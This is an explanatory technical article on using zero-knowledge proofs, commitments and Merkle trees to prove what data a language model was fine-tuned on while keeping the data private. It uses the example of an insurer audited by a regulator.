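# Hiding training examples in verifiable training: membership proofs, private sampling and selective disclosure of counts

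## Proving what a model was trained on without showing the data

A proof of training is cryptographic evidence that a machine-learning model results from running a declared training procedure on a particular dataset. The trainer trains the model and produces the proof, and the auditor checks it; a regulator is an auditor with legal powers. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns that the claim holds without seeing the training examples. Cryptographers have known about zero-knowledge proofs since the 1980s, but work on using them to prove how a model was trained began only in the 2020s.

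Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes an openly published language model, meaning it continues the model's training on a smaller collection chosen for the job. The collection holds 200,000 examples, mostly text licensed from publishers, with some medical records. A regulator wants to know that the company used nothing outside the declared collection for fine-tuning, and that medical items made up no more than 5% of each epoch (one pass over the data), which here is 10,000 items. The 5% figure comes from a simulated audit in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), whose design covers the whole process from declaring the data to checking the result. The auditor in that simulation receives a total of medical tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) together with a proof, and accepts the run without seeing any records.

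Cryptography is needed because the company has reasons not to let the regulator read the training data, and some of them are legal duties. Medical records are personal data, a publisher's licence may forbid passing copies to anyone else, and the choice of text is a trade secret. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that training corpora often fall under intellectual property law, privacy rules or contracts, and may remain inaccessible even in litigation. Disclosure laws ask for a published summary of sources, but the regulator has to take the company's word that the summary is accurate.

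### What tests on the finished model can show

The regulator could leave the data where it is and run a membership inference test on the model. The test measures how well the model predicts a given document. A suspiciously good prediction suggests that the document was in the training set.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such a test cannot serve as proof, and their reason is statistical. Anyone who accuses a developer on the strength of a test has to show that the test rarely accuses the innocent. Its false positive rate is

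FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S | H₀ ]

where x is the document, T(f, x) is the test's score for the model f, S is the range of scores that counts as a hit, and H₀ is the hypothesis that the training set did not contain x. The probability runs over models from training runs that left x out. An outsider has one model, does not know what else was in the training set, and cannot afford to train a large model again.

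Researchers have tried substitutes for those missing runs. One is to measure the score on documents that appeared after the training data was collected, but newer documents differ in topic and style, and the model may score them differently for that reason alone. Another is to compare the published text with versions that the author never published. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how this comparison can fail. In it, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" is as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training set. The model will still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter text than to the Leo Osborne text, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books.

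They do accept three kinds of evidence. An owner can plant a random string, called a canary, in a document before publishing it. If the model ranks that string among the k most predictable of N strings that were equally likely to have been planted, the false positive rate is at most k/N, so a place in the top ten of a thousand gives a rate of at most 1%. An owner can also watermark the text statistically, or get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. These methods show that particular text was in the training data, but the insurer's regulator needs to know that nothing else was, and needs a total.

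*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well a test can work when the missing comparison is available. It repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The publicly released model had gone through the same stage with the same data in the same order, but without the added documents, so it provided the comparison that an outsider lacks. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, the basic test caught 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. A refined score caught 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each type of source. If one tested document in a hundred really was in the training set, about 96 of every 100 flags from the basic test would be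 false.

Whole collections are much easier to detect. With thirteen matched pairs, the same researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, at the usual 5% significance level. These numbers come from one small model at one stage of its training, but they suggest that a publisher may well be able to find out whether a developer used its whole archive, provided it has a close reference model and comparable documents that the developer certainly did not use. The publisher must also supply the archive, so the test doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether the developer used any undeclared data but has no list of documents to check.

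A developer who expects a test can also prepare for it by paraphrasing the training text first. Ertan and colleagues found that this makes the best current tests perform worse, and they conclude that membership inference alone is insufficient for copyright auditing. They also note that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 American case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

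A model's weights do not determine the data it was trained on, so better statistics would not prove what that data was. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can lead to the same model, so nobody can prove from the model that an example was absent. Its method, forging, replaces a batch (the handful of examples behind one update of the weights) with other examples that produce almost the same update. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines whether, as a result, a model owner can rebut the claim that a document was in the training set.

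Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied that the errors in known forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding noise, so a verifier who recomputes the steps will notice them. This check works only if the verifier holds the data. Thudi and colleagues' conclusion is more useful to a regulator who does not. They concluded that the procedure is what one can audit, and named verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving that a computation ran correctly, as a promising way to do it.

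*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) was an earlier attempt to audit the training procedure without cryptography. The trainer keeps a log of intermediate weights and batches, and a verifier repeats some of the logged steps to check that the results roughly match. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues produced false logs that passed this check, using a fraction of the resources that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of optimisation than anyone has, and singled out commitments as a promising direction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists robust proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem.

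### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string. Suppose the insurer writes a manifest, a document that states its data rules, sampling rule, limits and training settings, and publishes the manifest's hash before training. If someone later changes the medical limit from 5% to 8%, the manifest's hash will no longer match the published one.

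A commitment is a short value that fixes some data now and lets its owner reveal the data later. It has to be binding, so the owner cannot later reveal different data, and hiding, so nobody can learn the data from it. A bare hash is binding but often not hiding. If the company hashes a field that reads either "diabetic" or "not diabetic", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Mixing in a long random number prevents this. In the notation of *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), the owner of a message m picks a random r, publishes c = Com(m; r), and keeps m and r. To open the commitment, the owner reveals both and the auditor recomputes c.

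A Merkle tree fixes a whole list with one hash. Take four examples with hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. The trainer hashes them in pairs, and then hashes the results:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Anyone who knows the root can use the third example and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂, to check that the example is on the list. The auditor computes h₃ from the example, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root. The hashes h₄ and h₁₂ are the example's Merkle path. The path grows by one hash each time the list doubles, so the insurer's 200,000 examples need paths of only 18 hashes.

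This check has an obvious drawback for the insurer, since the auditor has to see the third example and learns its position as well.

### Proofs that hide their evidence

A zero-knowledge proof removes that drawback. The standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind auditor. The prover wants to show that the balls differ in colour without saying which is which. The auditor hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who sees a difference answers correctly every time. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and the chance of twenty correct guesses in a row would be about one in a million. Repeating the test therefore convinces the auditor that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

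This game has the three properties that cryptographers require of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest prover with a true claim succeeds. Soundness means a false claim fails, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, in which a public statement x and a secret witness w must satisfy a relation that both parties know. For the insurer, the statement might be "I know an example with a licence tag and a path that leads from it to this root". The example and its path are the witness, and the auditor sees neither.

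When the training data is committed to by a hash, the auditor needs a stricter form of soundness called knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who passes must possess a valid witness. A hash compresses long inputs into a few bytes, so countless datasets would produce any given root, including many that nobody could ever find. A proof that a suitable dataset merely exists would therefore be close to worthless. Melissaris and colleagues include knowledge soundness in their definition. Akgül and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of witnesses that exist, so someone judging an implementation of their design should check that the underlying proof system provides the stronger property.

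Many systems produce succinct proofs, which are short and quick to check. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency world often call these proofs "zero-knowledge" whether or not they hide anything. This loose usage matters little to an auditor, but a company with medical records would make a serious mistake if it assumed that any proof with that label kept the records private.

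### From a single example to a training run

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, applied the idea to training as a whole and formulated the zero-knowledge proof of training. The trainer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that running a declared learning algorithm on that dataset produces that model. The auditor receives the two commitments, the algorithm's specification (such as the number of steps, learning rate and batch size) and the proof, while the dataset and model stay secret. Secrecy matters because a company that wants to prove it trained a model with privacy protection gains nothing if the proof exposes the data. Garg and colleagues built their first protocol for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

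In a simple case, a model predicts y as w times x, with a single weight w that starts at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The secret example is x = 2, y = 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (wx − y)·x = −8, so the update moves the weight to 0 − 0.1·(−8) = 0.8. The proof shows that some example under the commitment takes the weight from 0 to 0.8 by this rule. If both weights are public, though, anyone can work out that x times y equals 8. This leak comes from the published weights rather than the proof, and zero knowledge does not prevent leaks from values the parties choose to publish.

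A real run repeats such a step thousands of times with millions of weights or more. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every step for a large language model. In their system, the trainer first commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves how the model scores on them. This can certify a capability or the result of a safety check. Like the membership tests, however, it gives the insurer's regulator no proof of what the model was trained on, because it doesn't involve the training data. Akgül and colleagues do prove the training steps, but reduce the computation to be proved by training only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model.

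### What the regulator needs proved about the data

A proof of training alone would show the regulator only that some committed dataset produced the model. The insurer must also prove three claims about the data to answer the regulator's questions.

- **Every example was admissible.** Each example in each update is on the committed list and meets the declared rules on source, licence, preprocessing and content. This stops the company from slipping scraped text into the run halfway through.
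- **The batches follow the declared rule.** Without this claim the company could commit to 200,000 examples and then train on 5,000 that it picked by hand, all of them admissible. It could also try forging, by searching the admissible list for batches that imitate the updates from forbidden text. A draw that the company cannot steer leaves it nothing to search.
- **The totals stayed within the limits.** Admissibility says nothing about repetition. A thousand medical records, all properly on the list, amount to 20,000 medical items if the company uses each one twenty times in an epoch, which is double the limit.

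These claims are useful only if they are about the batches that actually changed the weights. Otherwise the company could prove them about a harmless set of batches and train the model on something else. The proof of each update shows that the batches in the claims are the ones that produced the update.

Akgül and colleagues fit the parts together in five stages.

1. **Commit.** Before training, the company publishes the Merkle root of its dataset, the hash of the starting weights and the hash of the manifest. It can lodge all three with a notary, such as a public registry, so that nobody can dispute the date.
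2. **Sample.** The company draws batches in one of two modes. In public sampling a published seed determines the draw, so anyone can recompute which entries the company used, and the company shows their Merkle paths. In private sampling the entry numbers stay hidden, and the company proves in zero knowledge that the examples are on the list.
3. **Prove each update.** For every batch the company proves that the examples are admissible, that the loss and gradient follow the manifest within stated rounding tolerances, and that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, did its work correctly. Each proof contains the hash of the weights before and after the step, so a skipped or reordered step breaks the chain.
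4. **Aggregate.** Thousands of separate proofs would be a nuisance to check. The company therefore proves that pairs of proofs are valid, then pairs of those, until one proof covers each epoch and a single proof covers the run. The epoch proofs also cover the limits on medical items and other categories.
5. **Verify.** The auditor checks the final proof against the published hashes and the dataset root, which took less than 200 milliseconds in the authors' tests.

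The company's records end up divided as follows.

| The auditor sees | The auditor does not see |
|---|---|
| Hash of the starting weights | Text and labels of the examples |
| Hash of the manifest | Activations and gradients inside each step |
| Merkle root of the dataset | Internal state of the optimizer |
| Hash of the final weights and, at release, the weights themselves | Entry numbers, under private sampling |
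| The proof, the rounding tolerances and the fact that the limits held | Category totals, until the company opens one |

The proof begins at the starting weights, whose hash is public, so it does not cover the data the original developer used to train the open model before the insurer downloaded it. "Nothing else was used" can therefore only mean that nothing else was used in the fine-tuning. Whether the final weights are public depends on the scheme. Garg and colleagues keep the model behind a commitment, whereas Akgül and colleagues have the company publish it at release, and anyone who downloads it can run membership tests on it or try to extract passages. For a company with medical records in its collection, that risk exists with or without a proof, and hiding the examples from the auditor does not reduce it.

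## Declaring the admissible examples and committing to them

Everything the insurer later proves refers to a list that it wrote itself, so the insurer has to fix the list, and the rules for what may go on it, before training starts.

The rules come first because the labels have to fit them. In Akgül and colleagues' design, the manifest lists the data sources and licences, the hashes of the permitted preprocessing programs, and the filters for eligible examples. It also fixes how the company draws batches, where the adapters sit in the model, the optimizer's settings, and how much rounding error the proofs may tolerate. Each proof of an update checks its own constants against the manifest's hash. When the researchers deliberately made the learning rate jump during a run or altered an optimizer constant, the proofs failed immediately.

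For the insurer's medical limit, a manifest entry might look like this:

```
category:       medical
assigned by:    classifier 5d81..., score of 0.5 or more
licences:       HOSP-02, PUB-11
preprocessing:  9f3c... (removes names and addresses)
limit:          10,000 items per epoch
```

The "assigned by" line is an addition to the published design, which covers licences, preprocessing versions and limits but has no rule for deciding which examples get the medical tag.

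Next, the company labels every example with a source, a licence, a preprocessing digest (the hash of the program that cleaned the text) and policy tags such as "medical". It hashes the example and its labels together, and the result is one leaf of the Merkle tree. A leaf could contain the following:

```
text:         Claim 4471: does the discharge letter mention diabetes?
answer:       Yes
source_id:    hospital-02
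license_id:   HOSP-02
proc_digest:  9f3c...
policy_tags:  medical
salt:         128 random bits, known only to the company
```

Akgül and colleagues compute the leaf as

lᵢ = H(xᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ metaᵢ)

where x is the text, y the answer, meta the labels, and the double bar joins the pieces end to end. An implementation should also record the length of each piece. "ab" followed by "c" gives the same string as "a" followed by "bc", so without the lengths the company could later open one leaf in two different ways.

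The company then builds the tree over its 200,000 leaves. Akgül and colleagues recommend a hash function designed for proof systems, such as Poseidon, because ordinary hash functions work on individual bits and take a lot of computation to prove. They also put public, restricted and test data under separate roots. The insurer could do the same with its medical records, so that an inspector can later draw examples from one part of the collection.

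Finally, the company files the dataset root, the manifest hash and the hash of the starting weights with a third party. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends using an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and filing the dataset hashes before training begins. If the company could file them afterwards, it could rewrite its labels to suit the run.

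An entry in such a log proves that the values existed by a certain date, but not that training had yet to begin. To rule out an earlier start, the choice of batches has to depend on randomness that appeared after the filing, because a run begun before then would have used the wrong batches. A company could also file several manifests and later produce whichever one suits it. The log should therefore require filings under the company's name, and the auditor should check for other manifests.

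### Why a leaf needs a secret salt

The published formula for the example leaf omits the salt and covers only the text, the answer and the labels. A leaf computed this way is as easy to guess as the bare hash of "diabetic" or "not diabetic", a consequence that Akgül and colleagues do not discuss.

Someone who knows how the insurer phrases its questions has only two answers to try for claim 4471. Even if there were 30,000 possible combinations of source, licence, preprocessing and tags, trying them all with both answers would take 60,000 hashes, which a laptop can compute in seconds. People who have never read a long document can't guess its text, but a publisher has its own articles. If it can reproduce the preprocessing, it can hash each article and look for a match. This would be a membership test with practically no false positives, far better than any of the statistical ones, and the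 company's choice of text would no longer be secret.

How serious this is depends on who sees the leaves. Under public sampling, the company hands over Merkle paths, each of which includes the hash of a neighbouring leaf that may belong to an example the auditor did not ask about. Under private sampling, the leaves stay inside the proof and only the root is public. Even then, someone who knew every other entry could use the root to test guesses about the last one. This could happen if a company added a handful of private records to a well-known public dataset.

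As with any hiding commitment, the remedy is a random number, here sᵢ:

lᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ metaᵢ)

Designers of digital credentials met the same problem earlier. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, defines an internet standard that uses salted hashes to reveal single items of a signed record, such as a person's age but not their address. According to OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective disclosure mechanics*, each salt under the standard must be unpredictable, contain at least 128 bits of randomness and never be reused. At 128 bits each, the insurer's salts take up about 3.2 megabytes. The company must not lose them, because it cannot open a leaf or prove anything about it without that leaf's salt.

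Liang and colleagues make a very similar argument about model weights. Their system rounds the weights to integers within a small range, so an auditor who suspects what a particular row of weights contains could recompute its commitment and confirm the guess. They prevent this by adding a random term to the commitment for each row i:

Cᵢ = Mᵢ₁g₁ + Mᵢ₂g₂ + … + Mᵢₙgₙ + ρᵢh

Here the M values are the weights, g₁ to gₙ and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, and ρᵢ is a fresh random number. The term ρᵢh is equally likely to be any element of the group, so Cᵢ carries no information about the row, however much computing power the auditor has. A salted hash is slightly weaker, since it hides the example only because nobody can search through 2¹²⁸ possible salts.

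This difference may matter under European privacy law if the third party is a public blockchain. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed such records in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2025). According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the Board considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient for confidentiality on a public blockchain. It also regards the hash of personal data as personal data, and it discusses perfectly hiding commitments as a separate technique. An insurer that follows this advice would publish its root and keep the leaves off the chain.

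Salting gives two copies of the same record unrelated hashes, so an auditor can't spot duplicates by comparing leaves. It also lets the company try new salts until it gets a root it likes, so the seed for sampling must not depend on the root alone. If the company hashes the text and the labels separately, each with its own salt, before combining them into the leaf, it can show an inspector an example's licence label without showing the text.

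### False labels

A commitment prevents the company from changing the labels later, but it does not ensure that they are true. If the company tags a scraped article as licensed and hashes it, every later proof will confirm that the article was admissible. This is the main weakness of the approach. Akgül and colleagues claim that their membership and quota checks defeat attacks that use out-of-policy examples, but those checks rely on the labels. They acknowledge that provenance capture is "only as good as what pipelines expose".

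The owner of a text is the natural party to confirm its source or licence. A publisher could sign the hash of each article it licenses to the insurer, and the insurer could prove that every example with that publisher's label has a valid signature.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) builds a system around signatures of this kind. An authority such as a hospital puts a dataset in a hash tree, bundles the root with an identifier and some attributes ("cancer", "female", "age 65+"), and signs the bundle. A company that provides a language model checks the signature, fine-tunes a model on the dataset, and commits to the signature, the bundle and the change in each layer's weights. When a user asks a question, the provider returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the authority's signature is genuine, without showing the user the dataset or the weights.

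Another part of the proof is meant to tie the model to the dataset. For each layer j the provider computes

Bⱼ = ⟨ΔWⱼ, vⱼ⟩

where ΔWⱼ is the change in the layer's weights and vⱼ is a list of pseudorandom numbers. The brackets mean that the provider multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The numbers in vⱼ come from the random values that the provider used when it committed to the signature and the bundle. The provider proves that it computed Bⱼ correctly, and that ΔWⱼ really is the difference between the new weights and the old ones.

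The relations that Namazi and colleagues prove do not support their claim of a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. A provider could train on any text and then combine the resulting weight changes with numbers derived from a bundle the authority had signed. The proof would pass because the differences and products would all be correct. The paper's soundness theorem is also narrower than the claim, since it counts a proof as forged only if it contains a bundle that the authority never signed.

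The system is fast partly because its proof does not cover the training. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 800 examples from a set of biomedical questions. On a MacBook Air, producing a proof took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, and checking it took 0.43 and 1.06 seconds. These figures need some caution because the paper also reports the same times for one and three datasets at 8 layers, and its comparison with other systems gives a proving time of 122 seconds.

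The signature is still useful because the insurer could check it as part of each example's admissibility and rely on the update proofs to link the examples to the weights. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining their system with a proof of training. They also note that their signature scheme can merge approvals from several bodies, such as an ethics board and a data committee, into one short signature.

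A signature moves the trust to the signing authority, which Namazi and colleagues assume is honest. A publisher has good reason not to sign text that it never licensed to the insurer. But it might sign an article whose rights belong to a freelancer, and it has little reason to care whether the insurer tags that article as medical.

Signing data when it is created would leave less room for error. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reviews such work for images and sound, including proofs that keep a photograph's record of origin verifiable after editing. It also covers microphones that sign their recordings, though none were on sale yet. Old articles and claims letters have no such signature, so the owner would have to sign most of the insurer's collection after the fact.

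The preprocessing label needs a different check, because a digest identifies a program but does not show that anyone ran it on this example. Secure hardware can provide evidence that the program ran. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that an auditor can verify that a program with a particular hash is running inside a genuine protected area of a processor, called an enclave, before trusting its output. Training a large model entirely inside an enclave is often impractical, because most widely available enclaves are on ordinary processors and large models need graphics chips, but cleaning text takes much less computation.

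*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this idea to the whole life of a model, from data preparation to deployment, and requires an authenticated record of every transformation. Physical attacks on the hardware are out of scope, as are side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing. The threat model includes a producer who declares inputs inaccurately, a problem no enclave can fully solve. An attested run can show that the program removed the names from a file, but not where the company got the file.

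Policy tags are a matter of judgement unless the manifest names a test. For example, people could disagree about whether a complaint about a rejected claim is a medical text if it mentions the customer's diabetes. If the manifest names a classifier and a cut-off score, the tag is computed, and the company can run that computation in an enclave or prove it. The classifier will make mistakes, but the regulator can examine the rule before accepting it. Allen and colleagues describe a system called ZkAudit that would let the regulator check the tags with a different classifier. Once the developer has supplied a proof of training, auditors can ask for the result of any function of the committed data, such as the number of examples without the medical tag that the second classifier would flag.

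All of these checks can miss things, so the auditor should also read some of the examples. After the company has filed its root, the auditor picks k leaves at random, and the company opens them. If a fraction f of the labels is false, the chance of finding at least one false label is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 300 leaves, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a company that mislabelled 1% of its collection, or 2,000 examples. If the company mislabelled only 20 examples, the chance falls to about 3%. Inspection can therefore show that false labels are rare, but not that there are none. As with the test sequences in Liang and colleagues' system, the selection of leaves must come after the commitment, because a company that knew it in advance would take care to label those examples correctly.

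A uniform draw from the declared examples can miss the ones that matter most in training, because the company may use some examples far more often than others. An auditor who instead picks random positions in the training batches, and asks the company to reveal the examples used there, is more likely to find the heavily repeated ones. Someone still has to read a few hundred records that the scheme was meant to hide. For medical text, this could be a doctor who is bound by confidentiality and reports only the number of errors.

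### What the declaration leaves uncovered

Even if every label is true, the proof still leaves out the data behind the starting weights. To cover that data, someone has to account for the original training run. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer writes a signed chain of records, one for each update, starting from a known initial state. A verifier checks the chain with occasional replays of single steps, and can ask whether the trainer used a given sample. On a model with two billion parameters, keeping these records made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

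They guarantee less than a zero-knowledge proof of every step would. The guarantee is probabilistic, and the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. The original developer also has to write the records during training, so the insurer can't get them for a model that was released without them. At best, the insurer can then choose a starting model whose developer published the training data.

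Permitted entries can also derive from forbidden material. A summary, a translation or a text written by another model may have an accurate source label and still carry the content of a book that the rules exclude. Comparing hashes does not detect this because the words are different, and Ertan and colleagues found that paraphrasing also weakens membership tests. The manifest can require every derived example to name its input and the program or model that produced it, with an attested record of that step, and can exclude derived text that has no such record. An owner or an inspector still has to vouch for the original input.

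The validation data, which the company uses to decide when to stop training, leaves a smaller gap. Akgül and colleagues set aside 5% of each category for validation and record where the data came from, but they do not prove anything about those batches. Validation examples never change the weights directly, although they influence which weights the company releases. A separate root for them would at least fix which examples were used.

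The model that customers use may not be the one in the proof. Anyone who downloads the weights can hash them and compare the result with the published value, but a customer who only sends questions to the insurer's server cannot. Liang and colleagues describe the risk that a service secretly runs a cheaper or weaker model than the one it advertised. The insurer could also run a later version with undeclared training data. Proofs of inference would address this risk by showing that a committed model produced a particular answer. ZKPROV's proof for each answer is not enough, because it ties the prompt and the answer to the signed bundle without proving that the model produced the answer. If the insurer updates its model every month, each update needs its own manifest, root and proof, starting from the hash of the previous month's weights.

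## Proving that a hidden example is on the committed list

Once training starts, the company has to show for every batch that the examples came from the list behind the filed root, without revealing the examples. The auditor knows the root R and the manifest's hash. The company keeps the rest hidden: an entry number i, a salt s, a text x, an answer y, the labels meta and a Merkle path p. It proves that it knows values for which

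Climb(i, H(s ‖ x ‖ y ‖ meta), p) = R, and meta satisfies the manifest

where Climb is the procedure that starts at a leaf and hashes upwards along its path.

### An eight-entry list

Take a list of eight examples, numbered 0 to 7, with leaves ℓ₀ to ℓ₇. To prove that entry 5 is on the list, the company needs three hashes: the neighbouring leaf ℓ₄, the hash h₆₇ of the last two leaves, and the hash h₀₁₂₃ of the first four. It computes

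h₄₅ = H(ℓ₄, ℓ₅)
h₄₅₆₇ = H(h₄₅, h₆₇)
R = H(h₀₁₂₃, h₄₅₆₇)

An auditor who checks an open path must know the order of the inputs to each hash, because H(a, b) and H(b, a) are different. In this example, the company's own branch is on the right at the top of the tree, then on the left, then on the right again. Writing 1 for right and 0 for left gives 101, the binary form of 5. The auditor therefore always learns the entry number.

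Under public sampling, the company can still keep the text hidden. It shows the leaf and its path, and proves in zero knowledge that it trained on the text behind the leaf. If the leaf is salted, the auditor learns nothing about the text, but does see, for example, that the company used entry 5 in steps 12, 340 and 2,901. Anyone who later learns what entry 5 is, perhaps because an inspector opened it, will also know in which steps the company used it.

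To hide the entry number as well, the company moves the three hashes inside the zero-knowledge proof. A proof system works with constraints, which are equations between hidden numbers, and all arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Constraints can't branch the way a program can, so the company supplies a hidden bit b at each level to put the two inputs in order:

left = (1 − b)·cur + b·sib
right = b·cur + (1 − b)·sib
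b·(1 − b) = 0

Here cur is the hash computed so far and sib is the next hash on the path. If b is 0, cur goes on the left; if b is 1, on the right.

Without the third equation, which forces b to be 0 or 1, the company could pass off any text as being on the list. Suppose it wants to do this with a scraped article whose leaf is c. It takes two real neighbouring hashes A and B from the tree and sets sib = A + B − c and b = (A − c)/(sib − c). The first two equations then give left = A and right = B, and the rest of the path leads to the true root. A reviewer should check that the implementation forces b to be 0 or 1 at every level.

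The proof should also fix the number of levels, so that the company cannot start halfway up the tree. A tree with 18 levels has room for 262,144 leaves. The insurer's 200,000 examples leave 62,144 spare places, which the company could fill with anything. Requiring i to be below 200,000 stops the company from using examples in those places. These checks don't show that the 64 examples in a batch are different from one another, which depends on the rule that draws them.

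### Checking the hidden labels

The labels are part of the leaf, so the same proof can test them against the manifest. If the manifest allows the licences HOSP-02 and PUB-11, the company encodes both as numbers and proves that its hidden licence number satisfies

(licence − HOSP-02)·(licence − PUB-11) = 0

The product is zero only if one of the factors is zero, so the auditor learns that the licence is one of the two, but not which. Akgül and colleagues check the licence and the preprocessing digest against lists of permitted values in the manifest. If a list is long, the company could put its values in a small separate tree and prove a second path through that tree.

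The company could also sort the examples into subtrees by category. If entries 4 to 7 of the small list were the medical ones, the top bit of the hidden entry number would show whether an example was medical, and a rule against medical text would only need to constrain this bit to 0. Akgül and colleagues tested membership in a restricted subtree with 5,000 synthetic sentences that imitate sensor readings, such as Wi-Fi measurements. If the subtrees have separate public roots, the company should also hide which root it uses for each example, with a product like the one for licences. Otherwise the auditor could see the category of every item in the batch.

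### Tying the list to the update

A membership proof alone shows only that the company knows an entry on its own list, so the proof of the update has to use the same example.

Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, give a clear version of this link. Their protocol proves that a trainer used differential privacy, which caps each example's influence on an update and adds random noise. For every pair (xⱼ, yⱼ) in a hidden batch, the proof checks that

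Verify(ρ, (xⱼ, yⱼ), πⱼ) = 1
gⱼ = ∇L(W, (xⱼ, yⱼ))

where ρ is the dataset root, πⱼ the path, L the loss, W the current weights and gⱼ the example's gradient. Both lines constrain the same hidden numbers, so the trainer cannot use one example for the path and another for the gradient.

The one-weight model from earlier shows why both proofs must use the same example. The example x = 2, y = 4 moved the weight from 0 to 0.8. Suppose the company scraped that example, and its list contains only x = 1, y = 3, which would move the weight to 0.3. The company can use the listed example to prove that it knows an example on the list, and separately use the scraped one to prove that some example moves the weight from 0 to 0.8. Both statements are true and both proofs pass, although the company trained only on forbidden data. A joint proof about a single example is impossible, because the listed example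 gives the wrong weight and the scraped one has no path to the root.

The labels also have to come from the same leaf as the text, or the prover could pair a scraped article with the licence label of a licensed one. A language model trains on token numbers, so if the leaf contains ordinary text, the proof must also cover the conversion into tokens. It is simpler to put the token numbers in the leaf and convert them back to text when an inspector wants to read an example.

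A designer may still want separate proofs, since the fastest proof system for membership may be a poor choice for gradients. *Zero-knowledge proofs for set membership* (Benarroch, Campanelli and colleagues, 2023) links such proofs through a shared commitment. The prover commits to a hidden element u, then gives one proof that the committed element is in the set and another that it has some further property. Because the commitment is binding, both proofs are about the same u.

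If the two proofs use different kinds of commitment, the prover has to show that both contain the same value, and this step is easy to get wrong. Benarroch and colleagues describe such a flaw in Zcoin, a cryptocurrency that used the Zerocoin protocol for anonymous payments. Its equality check treated two committed numbers as equal if they differed by a multiple of a fixed value, just as 1:00 and 13:00 look the same on a twelve-hour clock. Attackers could therefore find different numbers that passed the check.

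Some designs omit this proof. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. The training data is a table with a row for each customer. The gradient proof uses the table's columns, but the comparison with the bank's records needs whole rows, so the trainer publishes one commitment per column and one per row. The protocol doesn't check that the two sets of commitments describe the same table, so a dishonest trainer could commit to the columns of the stolen records and the rows of harmless ones, and pass both checks. Sharma explicitly assumes that the two sets match and ranks a proof of this as the most important future work.

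### The cost of the paths

The insurer's list needs 18 levels, so a batch of 64 examples, the size that Akgül and colleagues used, needs

64 × 18 = 1,152

hashes for its paths. One pass over the 200,000 examples takes 3.6 million.

The number of constraints needed to prove a hash depends on which hash function the company chose. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate about 1,500 constraints for a 30-level path built with Poseidon, or 50 per hash. Elsewhere in the paper they put a single hash at about 75, which would make 2,250 for the path. At 50 to 75 constraints per hash, an 18-level path takes between 900 and 1,350 constraints, and the insurer's batch takes between 57,600 and 86,400.

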